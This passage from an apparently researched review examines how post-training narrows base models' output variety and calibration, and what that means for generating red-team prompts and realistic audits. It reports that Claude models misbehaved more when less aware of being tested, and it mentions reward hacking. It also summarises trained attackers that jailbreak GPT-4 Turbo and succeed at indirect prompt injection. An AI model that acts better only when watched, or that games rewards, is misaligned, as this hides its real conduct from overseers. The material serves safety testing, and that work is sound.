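Suppose the starting model gives *a* 60% and *b* 40%, raters like *a* slightly more, so that its reward is 0.2 higher, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the starting ratio of 1.5 by e², or about 7.4, to give 11.1, which is a split of about 92 to 8. Halving β to 0.05 makes the split 99 to 1, and doubling it to 0.2 makes it 80 to 20. The result is the same whether raters prefer *a* because *b* is false or because *b* is a little less pleasant.

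If the two rewards are equal, the split stays at 60 to 40, so the formula doesn't by itself remove variety among equally good answers. In practice, rewards are rarely equal, and β is often small enough to turn a slight difference in reward into a large difference in probability. The reward also scores one answer at a time, so a model isn't penalized for telling every user the same joke, and a slightly weaker joke gets no credit for being different.

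Researchers disagree about the penalty's role. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that starts with some probability keeps some. That is correct, but the remaining probability can be tiny. With a reward gap of 1 and β at 0.1, the 60/40 split becomes about 33,000 to 1, so a researcher who draws a hundred samples will almost certainly not see the second answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the reward term and argues that the penalty only counteracts it. That seems the better description, because without any penalty, the best policy under the formula is always to give the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead.

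On this account RL-Zero should have collapsed, because AI2 used no KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training without the penalty lets a model rediscover varied answers. A simpler explanation is that these runs seem to have stopped far short of the endpoint the formula describes. Accuracy on school mathematics was 56% for the base model, 50% to 61% for the six RL-Zero versions, and 93% for Think. Another is that a reward that only marks answers right or wrong gives the model no reason to prefer one correct solution to another.

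SFT involves no reward, yet it reduced Think's variety more than any other stage. Like pretraining, it pushes the model to match the frequencies in its data, so if most of the demonstrations resemble each other, the outputs will too. Springer and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. This mechanism also fits text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on a selection of approved answers.

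Human preferences may also reduce variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typicality bias, in which people rating text tend to prefer what is familiar. If this bias adds α · log π₀(y) to the reward, the optimum becomes proportional to π₀(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β, which sharpens the peaks of the starting distribution. For a one-token answer, this is the same as lowering the temperature, so raising the temperature should undo it.

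### Can a tuned model get its variety back?

For each tuned 8-billion-parameter model, West and Potts raised the temperature on the random-integer task until the next-token distribution had at least as much entropy as the base model's. The integers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, and much of the extra probability had gone to tokens that weren't valid answers. Typicality bias therefore can't be the whole explanation, because it would only have sharpened the base model's distribution, and raising the temperature would have reversed that.

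Raising a tuned model's temperature can add far more nonsense than useful variety. Suppose the model gives its most likely token 98%, ten good alternatives 0.1% each, and ten thousand nonsense tokens 0.0001% each. At a temperature of 2, the most likely token falls to about 9%, but the good alternatives together get only 3% and the nonsense tokens get 88%. janus saw much the same thing with text-davinci-002, whose answers hardly changed at 1.4 and soon broke down into incoherent text at 1.9.

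Cutting off the least probable tokens removes nonsense, but a token with 99.9% probability may be a sign of mode collapse or the second half of a word the model has already begun. As janus pointed out, telling these apart takes some knowledge of what the text means.

Prompts can do more to restore variety. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, the user asks for several responses with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee, and a program picks one according to those probabilities. Because the model has to list several jokes in one response, it can't give its most likely joke five times. The method needs no training and works on assistants whose weights are private.

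The stated probabilities may not contribute much, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request to list all the answers, on questions with many valid ones. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the original verbalized prompt covered 77.6%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Since both prompts produce a list, the results suggest that most of the benefit comes from asking for several answers at once.

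Lists also have limits. Springer and colleagues asked their tuned models for several different stories in one conversation, and also tried having them brainstorm ideas before writing. Both methods raised diversity, but not to the base model's level. The answers in a list also aren't independent samples. As the number sequences show, a model with its earlier answers in context avoids repeating them, so common answers come up too rarely. That is fine for brainstorming but misleading for anyone who wants to know how common each answer should be.

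Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the reasoning format caused the Think models' collapse in diversity by making them answer without their usual reasoning. They conclude that it did not, and that diversity did not recover on any task. But summaries are an exception in their own scores. When the final Think model summarized forum posts without reasoning, its diversity score doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Its summaries also got worse, beating the reference summary 12.5% of the time instead of 38.2%, so some of the recovered variety probably came from bad summarizing.

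Other remedies change the training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. This increases the reward for rare outcomes, so the model learns to produce each outcome with probability proportional to its original reward, instead of always producing the one with the highest reward. *PRISM* (2026) lists related methods that reward rare outcomes or add a bonus for diversity. It also warns that adding more varied solutions to the training data isn't enough if training still collapses them into one dominant pattern.

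Sorensen and colleagues' *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) post-trains a model to cover a whole distribution of acceptable answers and to adjust to examples in the prompt. On multiple-choice tasks kept out of training, its accuracy matched the pretrained model's in ten comparisons, was higher in three and lower in two. On free-text tasks, it matched the pretrained model in 28 cases, did better in four and worse in one. These results are good for a tuned model, but the method mostly recovers what the base model could already do.

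The most ambitious remedy is Springer and colleagues' annotation-anchored training. During pretraining, another model adds short tags to each passage, such as its topic, location and characters. The new model learns to predict the tags as well as the text, and so learns how varied the content of its training data is. In fine-tuning, each demonstration gets tags too, but the loss excludes them, so the model learns to write a response for given tags without learning to prefer the tags common in the demonstrations. When it answers a request, it first samples tags and then writes a response to fit them.

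At 2.5 billion parameters, the standard base model had a story entropy of 8.56. Ordinary SFT reduced this to 6.88, while the new method kept it at 8.30, closing about 85% of the gap. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed within about a point. This was the method's best result, and it closed only about 73% of the gap at 0.6 billion parameters and 56% at 1 billion. Springer and colleagues compared the method only with SFT, so it is unclear whether the variety would survive later DPO or reinforcement learning. The method also has to start in pretraining. When they applied its fine-tuning step to an ordinary base model, diversity stayed close to that of standard SFT.

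Whether these remedies can replace the base model depends on what the variety is for. Someone who wants twenty different, usable ideas should probably ask an assistant for a list, since many of the base model's ideas will be off topic or badly written. A researcher who wants to know what a model learned from human text, and in what proportions, still needs the base model, because a prompt or a new training objective produces a different distribution, even if it is broad. The base model is also the standard for judging a remedy. Springer and colleagues could calculate how much of the gap they had closed only because they had also measured the base model, and outsiders can't measure the base models behind Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini.

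## Do base models write better red-team prompts and audit conversations?

The variety that post-training removes is useful in testing. Before releasing an assistant, its developer wants to know how it will respond to the huge range of things people type. Writing test prompts by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers often have one language model write them for another. Red teaming mostly needs single requests. In an audit, the model running the test plays the user over many turns and may also invent the system prompt and tool call results.

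Test prompts have to be varied because failures can be rare. Suppose a share *q* of the prompts a model writes would expose a certain failure. The chance that *n* independent prompts expose it at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is one in 100,000, half a million prompts have about a 99% chance of exposing the failure. If post-training the prompt-writing model has cut *q* to one in 100 million, the chance is only 0.5%, and the developer will probably conclude that the assistant is safe.

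They also have to be valid, meaning that they test what they are supposed to test. A string of nonsense that happens to set off a safety classifier is of little use for predicting what will go wrong with real users. Finally, they have to be realistic, because current models often notice that they are being tested. Anthropic found that its Claude models misbehaved more when researchers reduced this awareness, so an obvious test can make a model look safer than it is. Some other developers' models behaved better when they were less aware, so the bias has no simple correction.

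Assistants have trouble writing red-team prompts and audit conversations, most obviously because they refuse to. *AutoRed* (2025), which presents a method for generating adversarial prompts, tried three assistants as the generator and counted the prompts that passed a quality filter. Mistral-7B-Instruct produced 4,512 and the larger Mistral-Large produced 1,944. Llama3-8B-Instruct produced none, probably because of its stronger safety training. An assistant that does comply tends to produce the same few kinds of prompt, for the reasons given in the previous section.

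Assistants also write more politely and at greater length than the people they imitate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers talking to the same customer-service agent. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

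### Test questions from a base model

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter base model, as both the attacker and the chatbot it attacked. They made one copy act as a chatbot by starting its prompt with a hand-written dialogue. For the attacker, they wrote the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and had Gopher fill in the first item. They generated half a million different questions this way, had the chatbot answer them all, and used a classifier to find offensive replies.

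The chatbot replied offensively to 3.7% of the questions, which gave 18,444 failures to study. Only about 2% of the questions were offensive themselves, compared with 36% of a set that paid people had written to provoke a chatbot. The base model had mostly found ordinary questions that drew offensive replies, and people trying to break a chatbot are less likely to ask those.

Perez and colleagues then tried to raise the failure rate. In one method, they added five earlier questions to the list before asking for a new one. They chose these with probability proportional to exp(*r*/0.1), where *r* is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive, so a question with *r* = 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with *r* = 0.1. The new questions caused more failures than the originals and were about as varied. Fine-tuning the attacker on questions that had drawn offensive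 replies gave a similar failure rate with less variety.

Reinforcement learning had the largest effect. With the weakest penalty for drifting from the starting model, over 40% of the attacker's questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the same word because the attacker had converged on one kind of question. A stronger penalty produced questions about as varied and effective as human-written ones. Starting from a base model therefore doesn't prevent this loss of variety if the training rewards only drawing offensive replies.

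### Attackers rewarded for variety

The usual remedy is to reward variety as well. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) included a diversity term in its attacker's reward. Without that term, the attacker produced only a very narrow set of prompts. One prompt just repeated the same two words, so the prompts had lost validity as well as variety.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) got much of the variety in their attacks from goals produced separately from the attacker. They first had a language model write thousands of goals, or extract them from an existing dataset, each with its own test of success. They then trained an attacker to pursue whichever goal it was given. In the full version, the attacker makes several attempts in a row and gets a higher reward for an attempt that differs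 in style from its earlier ones. They measured style by taking the embedding of each attack and removing the part that reflects the goal. They also penalized length, because an attacker can look more varied by adding irrelevant text.

The task was to get GPT-4 Turbo to break its safety policies. Both diversity scores in this table are based on embeddings, and higher scores mean more variety.

| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate (%) |
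|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no red-team training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Trained for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96 |
| Trained with a bonus for novelty | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69 |
| Trained on assigned goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89 |
| Same, with several attempts in a row | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86 |
| Same, rewarded for varied style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79 |

The last three attackers are a large improvement on attackers trained for success alone, but they mostly ignored their goals. The success rates above come from a general moderation classifier. When judged by the test written for each goal, the attacker that made single attempts succeeded 15% of the time, and those that made several succeeded 3% of the time. Diversity scores can also be misleading. Attacks from training with a novelty bonus scored as fairly diverse, but Beutel and colleagues read them and found them quite uniform.

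The method did better on indirect prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in a web page or tool result that the target will read. Success was measured only by each goal's own test, so the attacker couldn't succeed by ignoring the goal. Success rose from 2% to 42%, while overall diversity fell only from 0.23 to 0.20. The attacker doesn't need to produce as much variety itself if a list of goals can supply it.

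None of these attackers was a base model. They all started from a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, because an attacker with safety training might refuse the task. This kind of model is probably the strongest alternative to a base model for red teaming, since it complies like a base model and can also take directions. Companies that train their own models can easily keep such a version, but outsiders have to use open models with weak safety training, such as the Mistral model that did best in *AutoRed*.

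Diversity rewards can be hard to use. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trained attackers from Qwen3-8B and found that reinforcement learning made them more successful, but that the successful attacks were slightly less varied than those the model wrote before training. Adding a diversity reward improved both in some runs and ruined the attacker in others. (The paper calls the starting point the base model, as red-teaming papers often do, but it means the model before red-team training, which may already be an assistant.)

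Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, defined variety by what an attack does. They crossed 14 kinds of harm with 11 styles of attack to make a grid of 154 cells, and kept the most effective attacks found for each cell. Four attackers shared the styles, and every few hundred steps the training program reassigned each style according to which attacker was producing it most. Coverage, the share of cells with at least one attack, was 27.6% higher than with earlier methods. Such a grid is easier to interpret than an average similarity, but it misses kinds of attack that aren't listed in it.

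The attackers in that study started from GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, but Wang and colleagues didn't also try an assistant. Nobody seems to have published a matched-pair comparison on red-team prompts. The work above can't substitute for one, because Gopher wasn't compared with an assistant and OpenAI's attackers weren't compared with a base model. A useful experiment would give the same goals to a base model, its assistant and a version of the assistant trained without refusals, then count the different failures each one found per thousand valid prompts.

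### Drafting with a base model and refining with an assistant

The best direct evidence comes from other kinds of generated data. In *BARE* (short for Base-Refine), Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) used the base and assistant versions of the same model, mainly Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters. They showed the base model three examples and had it write another, repeating this 500 or 1,000 times. An assistant then revised each draft separately, with instructions to correct mistakes and match the style of real examples but keep the theme. In one case, the base model wrote a school mathematics problem and answered it incorrectly, and the assistant clarified the question and fixed the reasoning.

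The base model's drafts were more varied than what the 70-billion-parameter assistant wrote on its own. The average similarity between two mathematics problems was 0.313 for the base model and 0.421 for the assistant, and for emails it was 0.350 and 0.450. The true differences are probably larger, because the base model sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and the assistant at 1.0, and lower temperatures reduce variety. When the models chose their own topics for online forum posts, the base model covered 19 of the 20 topics in 500 posts and the assistant covered 14. The base model was less varied than the assistant only on questions about the output of programs, where it kept copying phrases from the three examples.

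The base model's drafts were also worse individually. Zhu and colleagues mixed each generated item with three real ones and asked GPT-4o to pick out the low-quality one. GPT-4o would miss an item as good as the real ones 75% of the time. It missed the base model's mathematics problems 44% of the time and the assistant's 51%. After refinement, it missed the base model's problems 54% of the time, and their average similarity had hardly changed, at 0.305.

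For emails, however, refinement raised similarity from 0.350 to 0.406, more than halfway back to the assistant's own level. Messages from simulated users are more like emails than mathematics problems, so anyone who tries this method on test prompts should check that the refiner isn't making them uniform and polished again.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the data was useful by fine-tuning a small assistant on 1,000 generated mathematics problems and scoring it on 500 questions from GSM8K. The model scored 21.8% before fine-tuning, and the table shows its score afterwards.

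| Who wrote the drafts | No refinement (%) | Refined by the Llama assistant (%) | Refined by GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B assistant | 17.8 or 22.4 | 25.4 | 30.8 |
| Llama 70B base model | 22.4 | 29.8 | 35.8 |

The paper gives two different figures for the assistant's unrefined data. Its headline claim of a 101% improvement over data from the assistant alone comes from comparing 35.8 with 17.8. If the other figure is right, the improvement is 60%. In both comparisons, only one side had help from GPT-4o.

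Comparing refined scores that share a refiner is a fairer test. In both such comparisons, the base model's drafts scored 4 to 5 points higher after refinement than the assistant's. Switching the refiner to GPT-4o added 5 to 6 points for the same drafts, so the choice of refiner mattered at least as much. On 500 questions, a difference of 4 or 5 points could partly be luck, though it went the same way both times.

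Results on the other tasks depended on model size. With the 8-billion-parameter pair, the two-step method beat the assistant alone on all five tasks where the assistant produced usable data. With the 70-billion-parameter pair, it won on three of six tasks, lost on two by a point or less, and clearly lost on spam detection. The weaker result with the larger pair is a little surprising because the variety gap tends to grow with size, but a larger assistant also makes fewer mistakes that a second step could fix.

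None of the tasks was red teaming. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the method for evaluation sets, which seems reasonable, but examples that teach mathematics well don't necessarily expose failures well. A refiner with safety training might also refuse to improve a harmful request, or make it harmless without saying so. The method looks most promising for tests whose prompts are harmless, such as tests for sycophancy, where an assistant tells users what they want to hear.

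### More realistic first messages, but not more realistic audits

A 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, tried base models on that kind of test. The fellows took the first message of many conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a short description of each message. A generator then had to turn a description into a message that a real user might have sent.

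They built three generators from base models. They prompted Llama 3.1 405B with many descriptions paired with the real messages, without fine-tuning it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 200,000 such pairs and DeepSeek V3.1 on 20,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then tried to pick the real message from a pair with the same description, one real and one generated.

All three generators fooled it much more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, even when Haiku had many of the same examples in its prompt. But Haiku isn't the assistant version of any of these models, so post-training may explain only part of the gap. The fellows' experiment shows that these base models imitate users well, but it would have shown more about post-training if it had included the Llama and DeepSeek assistants.

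The fine-tuned models followed the descriptions better than the many-shot model did. When the fellows tried 45 descriptions of coding requests, taken from one author's use of the programming assistant Claude Code, every generator's output became less realistic and less accurate. The many-shot model handled the change poorly, and the fine-tuned DeepSeek model handled it best. This drop in quality is a serious limitation because many current audits are about coding agents.

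The fellows then connected the many-shot generator to Petri, an open-source program in which one model, the auditor, tests another, the target. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could describe the message it wanted, receive several versions, and send one to the target, Claude Sonnet 4. The fellows ran ten audits on each of five sycophancy scenarios, with up to thirty turns per audit.

They measured realism by having a judge, again Claude Sonnet 4.5, read an audit alongside a real conversation and pick the one it thought was real. The realism win rate is how often it picks the audit, so 50% means it can't tell them apart. The real conversations came from WildChat users in strange or vulnerable situations, so that the subject matter wouldn't give the audits away too easily. With the generator, the win rate rose from 23% to 47% for first messages but did not improve for whole audits.

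To find out why, the fellows read the judge's written reasoning and counted the reasons it gave for identifying conversations as audits. The generator had cut mentions of unrealistic user behaviour from 21% to 7%. But the judge still often cited harmful subject matter and a neat storyline, in which the user escalates step by step as if following a plan. It also cited harmful subjects as grounds for suspicion in real conversations, so that complaint is hard to avoid. It rarely cited a neat storyline in real conversations, so the storyline is the better thing to fix.

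This result makes sense because the base model chose the words, while an assistant still planned the conversation, decided what the user would say next and picked which version to use. Olmo 3's Think model showed a similar split, with phrases that were more varied but stories that were more alike. The fellows concluded that the generator, in its current form, wasn't worth adding to Petri. They suggested planning more natural conversations, designing new scenarios, or using data from real deployments.

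### Models trained to be users

If the problem is that an assistant plans the conversation, a model trained to play the user throughout might help. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained such models, which they called user language models (UserLMs), on about 344,000 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o first summarized in general terms what each user wanted. The models then learned to write the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special marker where the real user had stopped replying.

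The closest thing to a matched-pair test for simulated users compares two models trained in the same way, one from the Llama 3 8B base model and the other from its assistant version.

| Measure | Started from assistant | Started from base model | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of first messages (higher is more varied) | 89.0 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words copied from the summary (%) | 8.9 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
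| Ending the conversation at the right time (F1 score) | 57.0 | 63.5 | – |
| Human-written, according to an AI-text detector (%) | 56.5 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the role of the user (%) | 95.5 | 94.0 | – |
| Sticking to the original request (%) | 97.8 | 94.7 | – |

The base model was a better starting point than the assistant for every aspect of sounding like a user, but slightly worse for staying on task. The gap was strikingly large given that both versions were trained on about a million examples of user messages, which still didn't remove the assistant's style. Starting from a larger assistant was even worse on a second collection of real conversations, where the model trained from the 8-billion-parameter assistant predicted what users wrote less well than the one trained from a 1-billion-parameter assistant.

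Only prompting the base model would not have worked as well. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On the second collection, with the summary in the prompt, perplexity was 40.9 for the base model before further training, 36.3 for the assistant and 7.4 for the UserLM. The base model did worse than the assistant, perhaps because the chat format was unfamiliar. Its advantage here was how well it learned from further training.

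Naous and colleagues also had simulated users bring mathematics and programming tasks to GPT-4o. It solved 74.6% of them when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when the UserLM did. They attribute the drop to more realistic users, but some of it may come from how they ran the experiment. They discarded any UserLM message longer than 25 words, so that it couldn't state the whole problem at once, and filtered out repeated messages and some common opening words. The UserLM also often added demands that weren't part of the task. The filters and the added demands could both make the tasks harder, whether or not real users behave that way.

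Zhou and colleagues compared the same model with real people, and it did badly. Their overall score combines how closely a simulated user matches people's behaviour, how often the agent succeeds with that user, and how the user rates the agent afterwards. Real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best prompted assistant, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and the UserLM scored 62.0. The UserLM's small size doesn't fully explain its low score, because Qwen2.5-7B, a prompted assistant with slightly fewer parameters, scored 69.5.

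The UserLM put almost twice as many order numbers and similar details into its messages as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, less often with the UserLM, and more often with most prompted assistants, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low rate with the UserLM to its trouble following complicated instructions, so an agent's failure with a simulated user is weak evidence that the user is realistic.

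In the first study, the model had to sound like someone chatting with an assistant, which it had learned from WildChat. In the second, it had to play a particular customer with particular constraints. Audits need both abilities, because a sycophancy test doesn't work if the simulated user doesn't push back. A larger model trained the same way might do both, although Naous and colleagues point out that few companies release the base models this would need.

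### Improving the whole audit with assistants

The largest gains in audit realism so far have come without base models. For version 2.0 of Petri, Anthropic added a classifier that checks the auditor's moves for realism and rewrote implausible scenarios. Each change made the target models less likely to notice they were being tested. In later work on reward hacking, where a model cheats to pass a task, Anthropic gave the auditor system prompts, tools and code from real deployments, and the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. When scenarios were very high-stakes or implausible, the task itself still revealed that it was an audit.

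*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) introduced critique refinement. For each move, the auditor drafts a message or tool result and shows it to the target model, which explains what seems unrealistic. The auditor writes a new version, and the target picks the more realistic of the two. That version is then compared with the next revision. Several of these processes can run in parallel, with a knockout tournament between their results to choose the version used in the audit.

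Critique refinement tripled the realism win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and raised it for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The targets also mentioned being tested about half as often. Unlike the prompt generator, critique refinement can change what happens in a conversation as well as how the user phrases it. The audits became more gradual and less blatant. But all the win rates stayed below 50%, so the models could still usually tell an audit from a real conversation.

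These win rates may be somewhat inflated, because the target that criticized the drafts was usually also the final judge, and the auditor had been learning what convinces that model. Early trials with other judges also showed improvement. Each similar gain in realism takes several times more computation. When the researchers used a similar amount of computation to run more branches of each audit instead, they found more bad behaviour in current models, though the audits were less realistic. Critique refinement is therefore most valuable when the worry is that a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested.

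The same paper put the target inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, so that the auditor had less to invent. This helped on audits designed to look for bad behaviour, but not on recreations of 50 ordinary coding tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 as the target. The win rate against real transcripts, averaged over several auditors and conditions, was 15.8% for standard Petri and 13.6% with the coding program. Yet when the judge compared the two kinds of audit directly, it chose the one with the coding program 59.2% of the time. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* therefore warns that beating another synthetic audit doesn't guarantee a better score against real transcripts. The same warning applies to comparisons between base-model and assistant prompts.

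Nobody seems to have tried using a base model in critique refinement. The two would fit well together, because an assistant revising its own draft starts from the kind of message an assistant would write, while a base model could supply several very different candidates for the contest. The Fellows' generator already does this for opening messages at close to 50% realism. For later turns, the base model would need to continue the actual conversation instead of working from an assistant's description of what the user should say, so that the assistant no longer decides where the conversation goes.

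## Are a base model's probabilities a better measure of uncertainty?

When a model spreads its probability over several answers to a factual question, the spread can show a researcher how far to trust the most likely one. Post-training concentrates the probability on fewer answers. If it does this whether or not the favoured answer is right, the probabilities become much less useful. Researchers often rely on these probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that studies use models to grade other models' outputs and use confidence to filter training data, mostly without checking whether that confidence is reliable. They also checked developers' reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

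### Measuring calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *q*, a share *q* of the answers given with that confidence are right:

P(correct | confidence = q) = q

The usual summary of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

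ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the average squared difference between each confidence *q* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its confidences fall into two bins.

| Bin | Answers | Confidence | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
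| High | 60 | 90% | 45 | 75% |
| Low | 40 | 60% | 24 | 60% |

The low bin has no gap and the high bin has a gap of 15 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. The Brier score is 0.222. If the model lowered its 90% confidence to 75%, the ECE would be zero and the Brier score would fall to 0.209.

A model that gave 69% confidence to every answer would also have an ECE of zero, because 69 of the 100 answers are right, but its confidence wouldn't help find the 31 mistakes. Its Brier score would be worse, at 0.214 instead of 0.209. A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so it doesn't change if a model inflates all its confidences equally, and it can't detect overconfidence.

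All of these measures need a confidence for each answer, which a researcher can get in several ways. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher can read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. This doesn't work for free-text answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but divide the probability between them. The researcher can instead sample many answers and count how many agree in meaning, or ask the model to state its confidence, as in "I am 80% sure". But a base model that writes "80%" is predicting what the speaker in the document would say, so its stated confidence may be badly calibrated even when its token probabilities are good.

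### Why next-token training produces calibration

Consider all the questions on which a model gives its favourite answer a probability *q*, and suppose that answer turns out to be the one in the text a share *p* of the time. The average loss is

L = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

If *q* is 70% and *p* is 60%, the loss is 0.696. Lowering *q* to 60% reduces it to 0.673. The model can make this improvement by giving 60% whenever it would have given 70%, without learning any new facts.

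Training finds such improvements by following the slope of the loss. If *t* is a small shift in the log-odds, log[q / (1 − q)], then

dL/dt = q − p

The slope of the loss equals the calibration error, so training keeps reducing that error until it reaches zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar argument about whole outputs. It multiplies the probability of every output whose probability is above a threshold by a factor *s* and shows that the slope of the loss at *s* = 1 measures miscalibration. If that slope isn't zero, slightly raising or lowering *s* would reduce the loss.

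Rewarding correct answers doesn't train a model to match its probabilities to how often each answer is right. Suppose that, on some type of question, one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%. Always giving the first answer earns the highest average reward, so training pushes the model toward doing that, even though the answer is wrong 40% of the time. The penalty for drifting from the starting model can limit this shift, but it doesn't pull the probability toward 60% in particular. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a right-or-wrong reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and the same for admitting ignorance as for a mistake.

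### Early evidence from multiple-choice questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest models were well calibrated. Calibration improved with size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced accuracy and calibration, because the models chose that option too rarely.

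"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also introduced P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when shown a question with a proposed answer. It worked reasonably well when the prompt contained examples of such judgements. Without them, it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included the plots that became the best-known illustration of the problem. They compare GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Confidence closely matched accuracy before post-training but not after. On multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams, the base and tuned models did equally well on average, so post-training seems to have made GPT-4's calibration worse without improving this kind of accuracy much.

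### Grouping answers by meaning

Calibration is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions because the whole answer is one token. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether calibration extends to free text. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. The model's confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, and the model counts as correct if that group's answer is correct. For example, if 35 of the 50 samples mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

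Pretraining wouldn't obviously calibrate this number, since its loss only scores single tokens. Their explanation has three steps. They first prove that a model is calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of a certain type would lower its loss. The adjustment raises or lowers the probability of every wording of the most common meaning, depending on the model's confidence in that meaning. They then assume that pretraining has already made any such adjustment that is easy for the network to learn. Finally, they argue that the adjustment is easy to learn when the network can predict, before writing the first word, how its own answers will be distributed. To make "Paris" less likely overall, the network has to change the probability of the first token, and it can only do this sensibly if it can already predict which answers are likely to follow each opening. They proved only weaker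 versions of the second and third steps.

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated on questions they can answer directly, but it makes no prediction about models trained with rewards or preferences. It also suggests that chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, will worsen calibration even in a base model, because on a hard problem the model can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps.

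Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with over 650 evaluations of base and tuned models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. They asked the models for a short answer, a full sentence or, for the mathematics problems, chain-of-thought reasoning.

Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated for short and one-sentence answers. More accurate models weren't better calibrated, though they had been in the multiple-choice tests. With chain-of-thought, base models were underconfident on mathematics. On the school problems in GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but far fewer than 100% of the samples gave that answer. Tuned models weren't reliably calibrated for any of the three kinds of answer, and were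 usually overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models and each kind of answer, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration was poor where the add-on failed to learn this distribution, which happened mostly with chain-of-thought. This is good evidence for the theory because the add-on learns only from the model's own answers and never sees which ones are correct.

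Qwen2.5's replies to bare questions suggest that it probably saw many questions and answers in pretraining, yet its base versions were calibrated here. The theory can explain this, because a model is still trained with the next-token loss on instruction data mixed into pretraining. This contamination may therefore be less of a problem for measuring uncertainty than for studying variety.

### What tuning does to matched pairs

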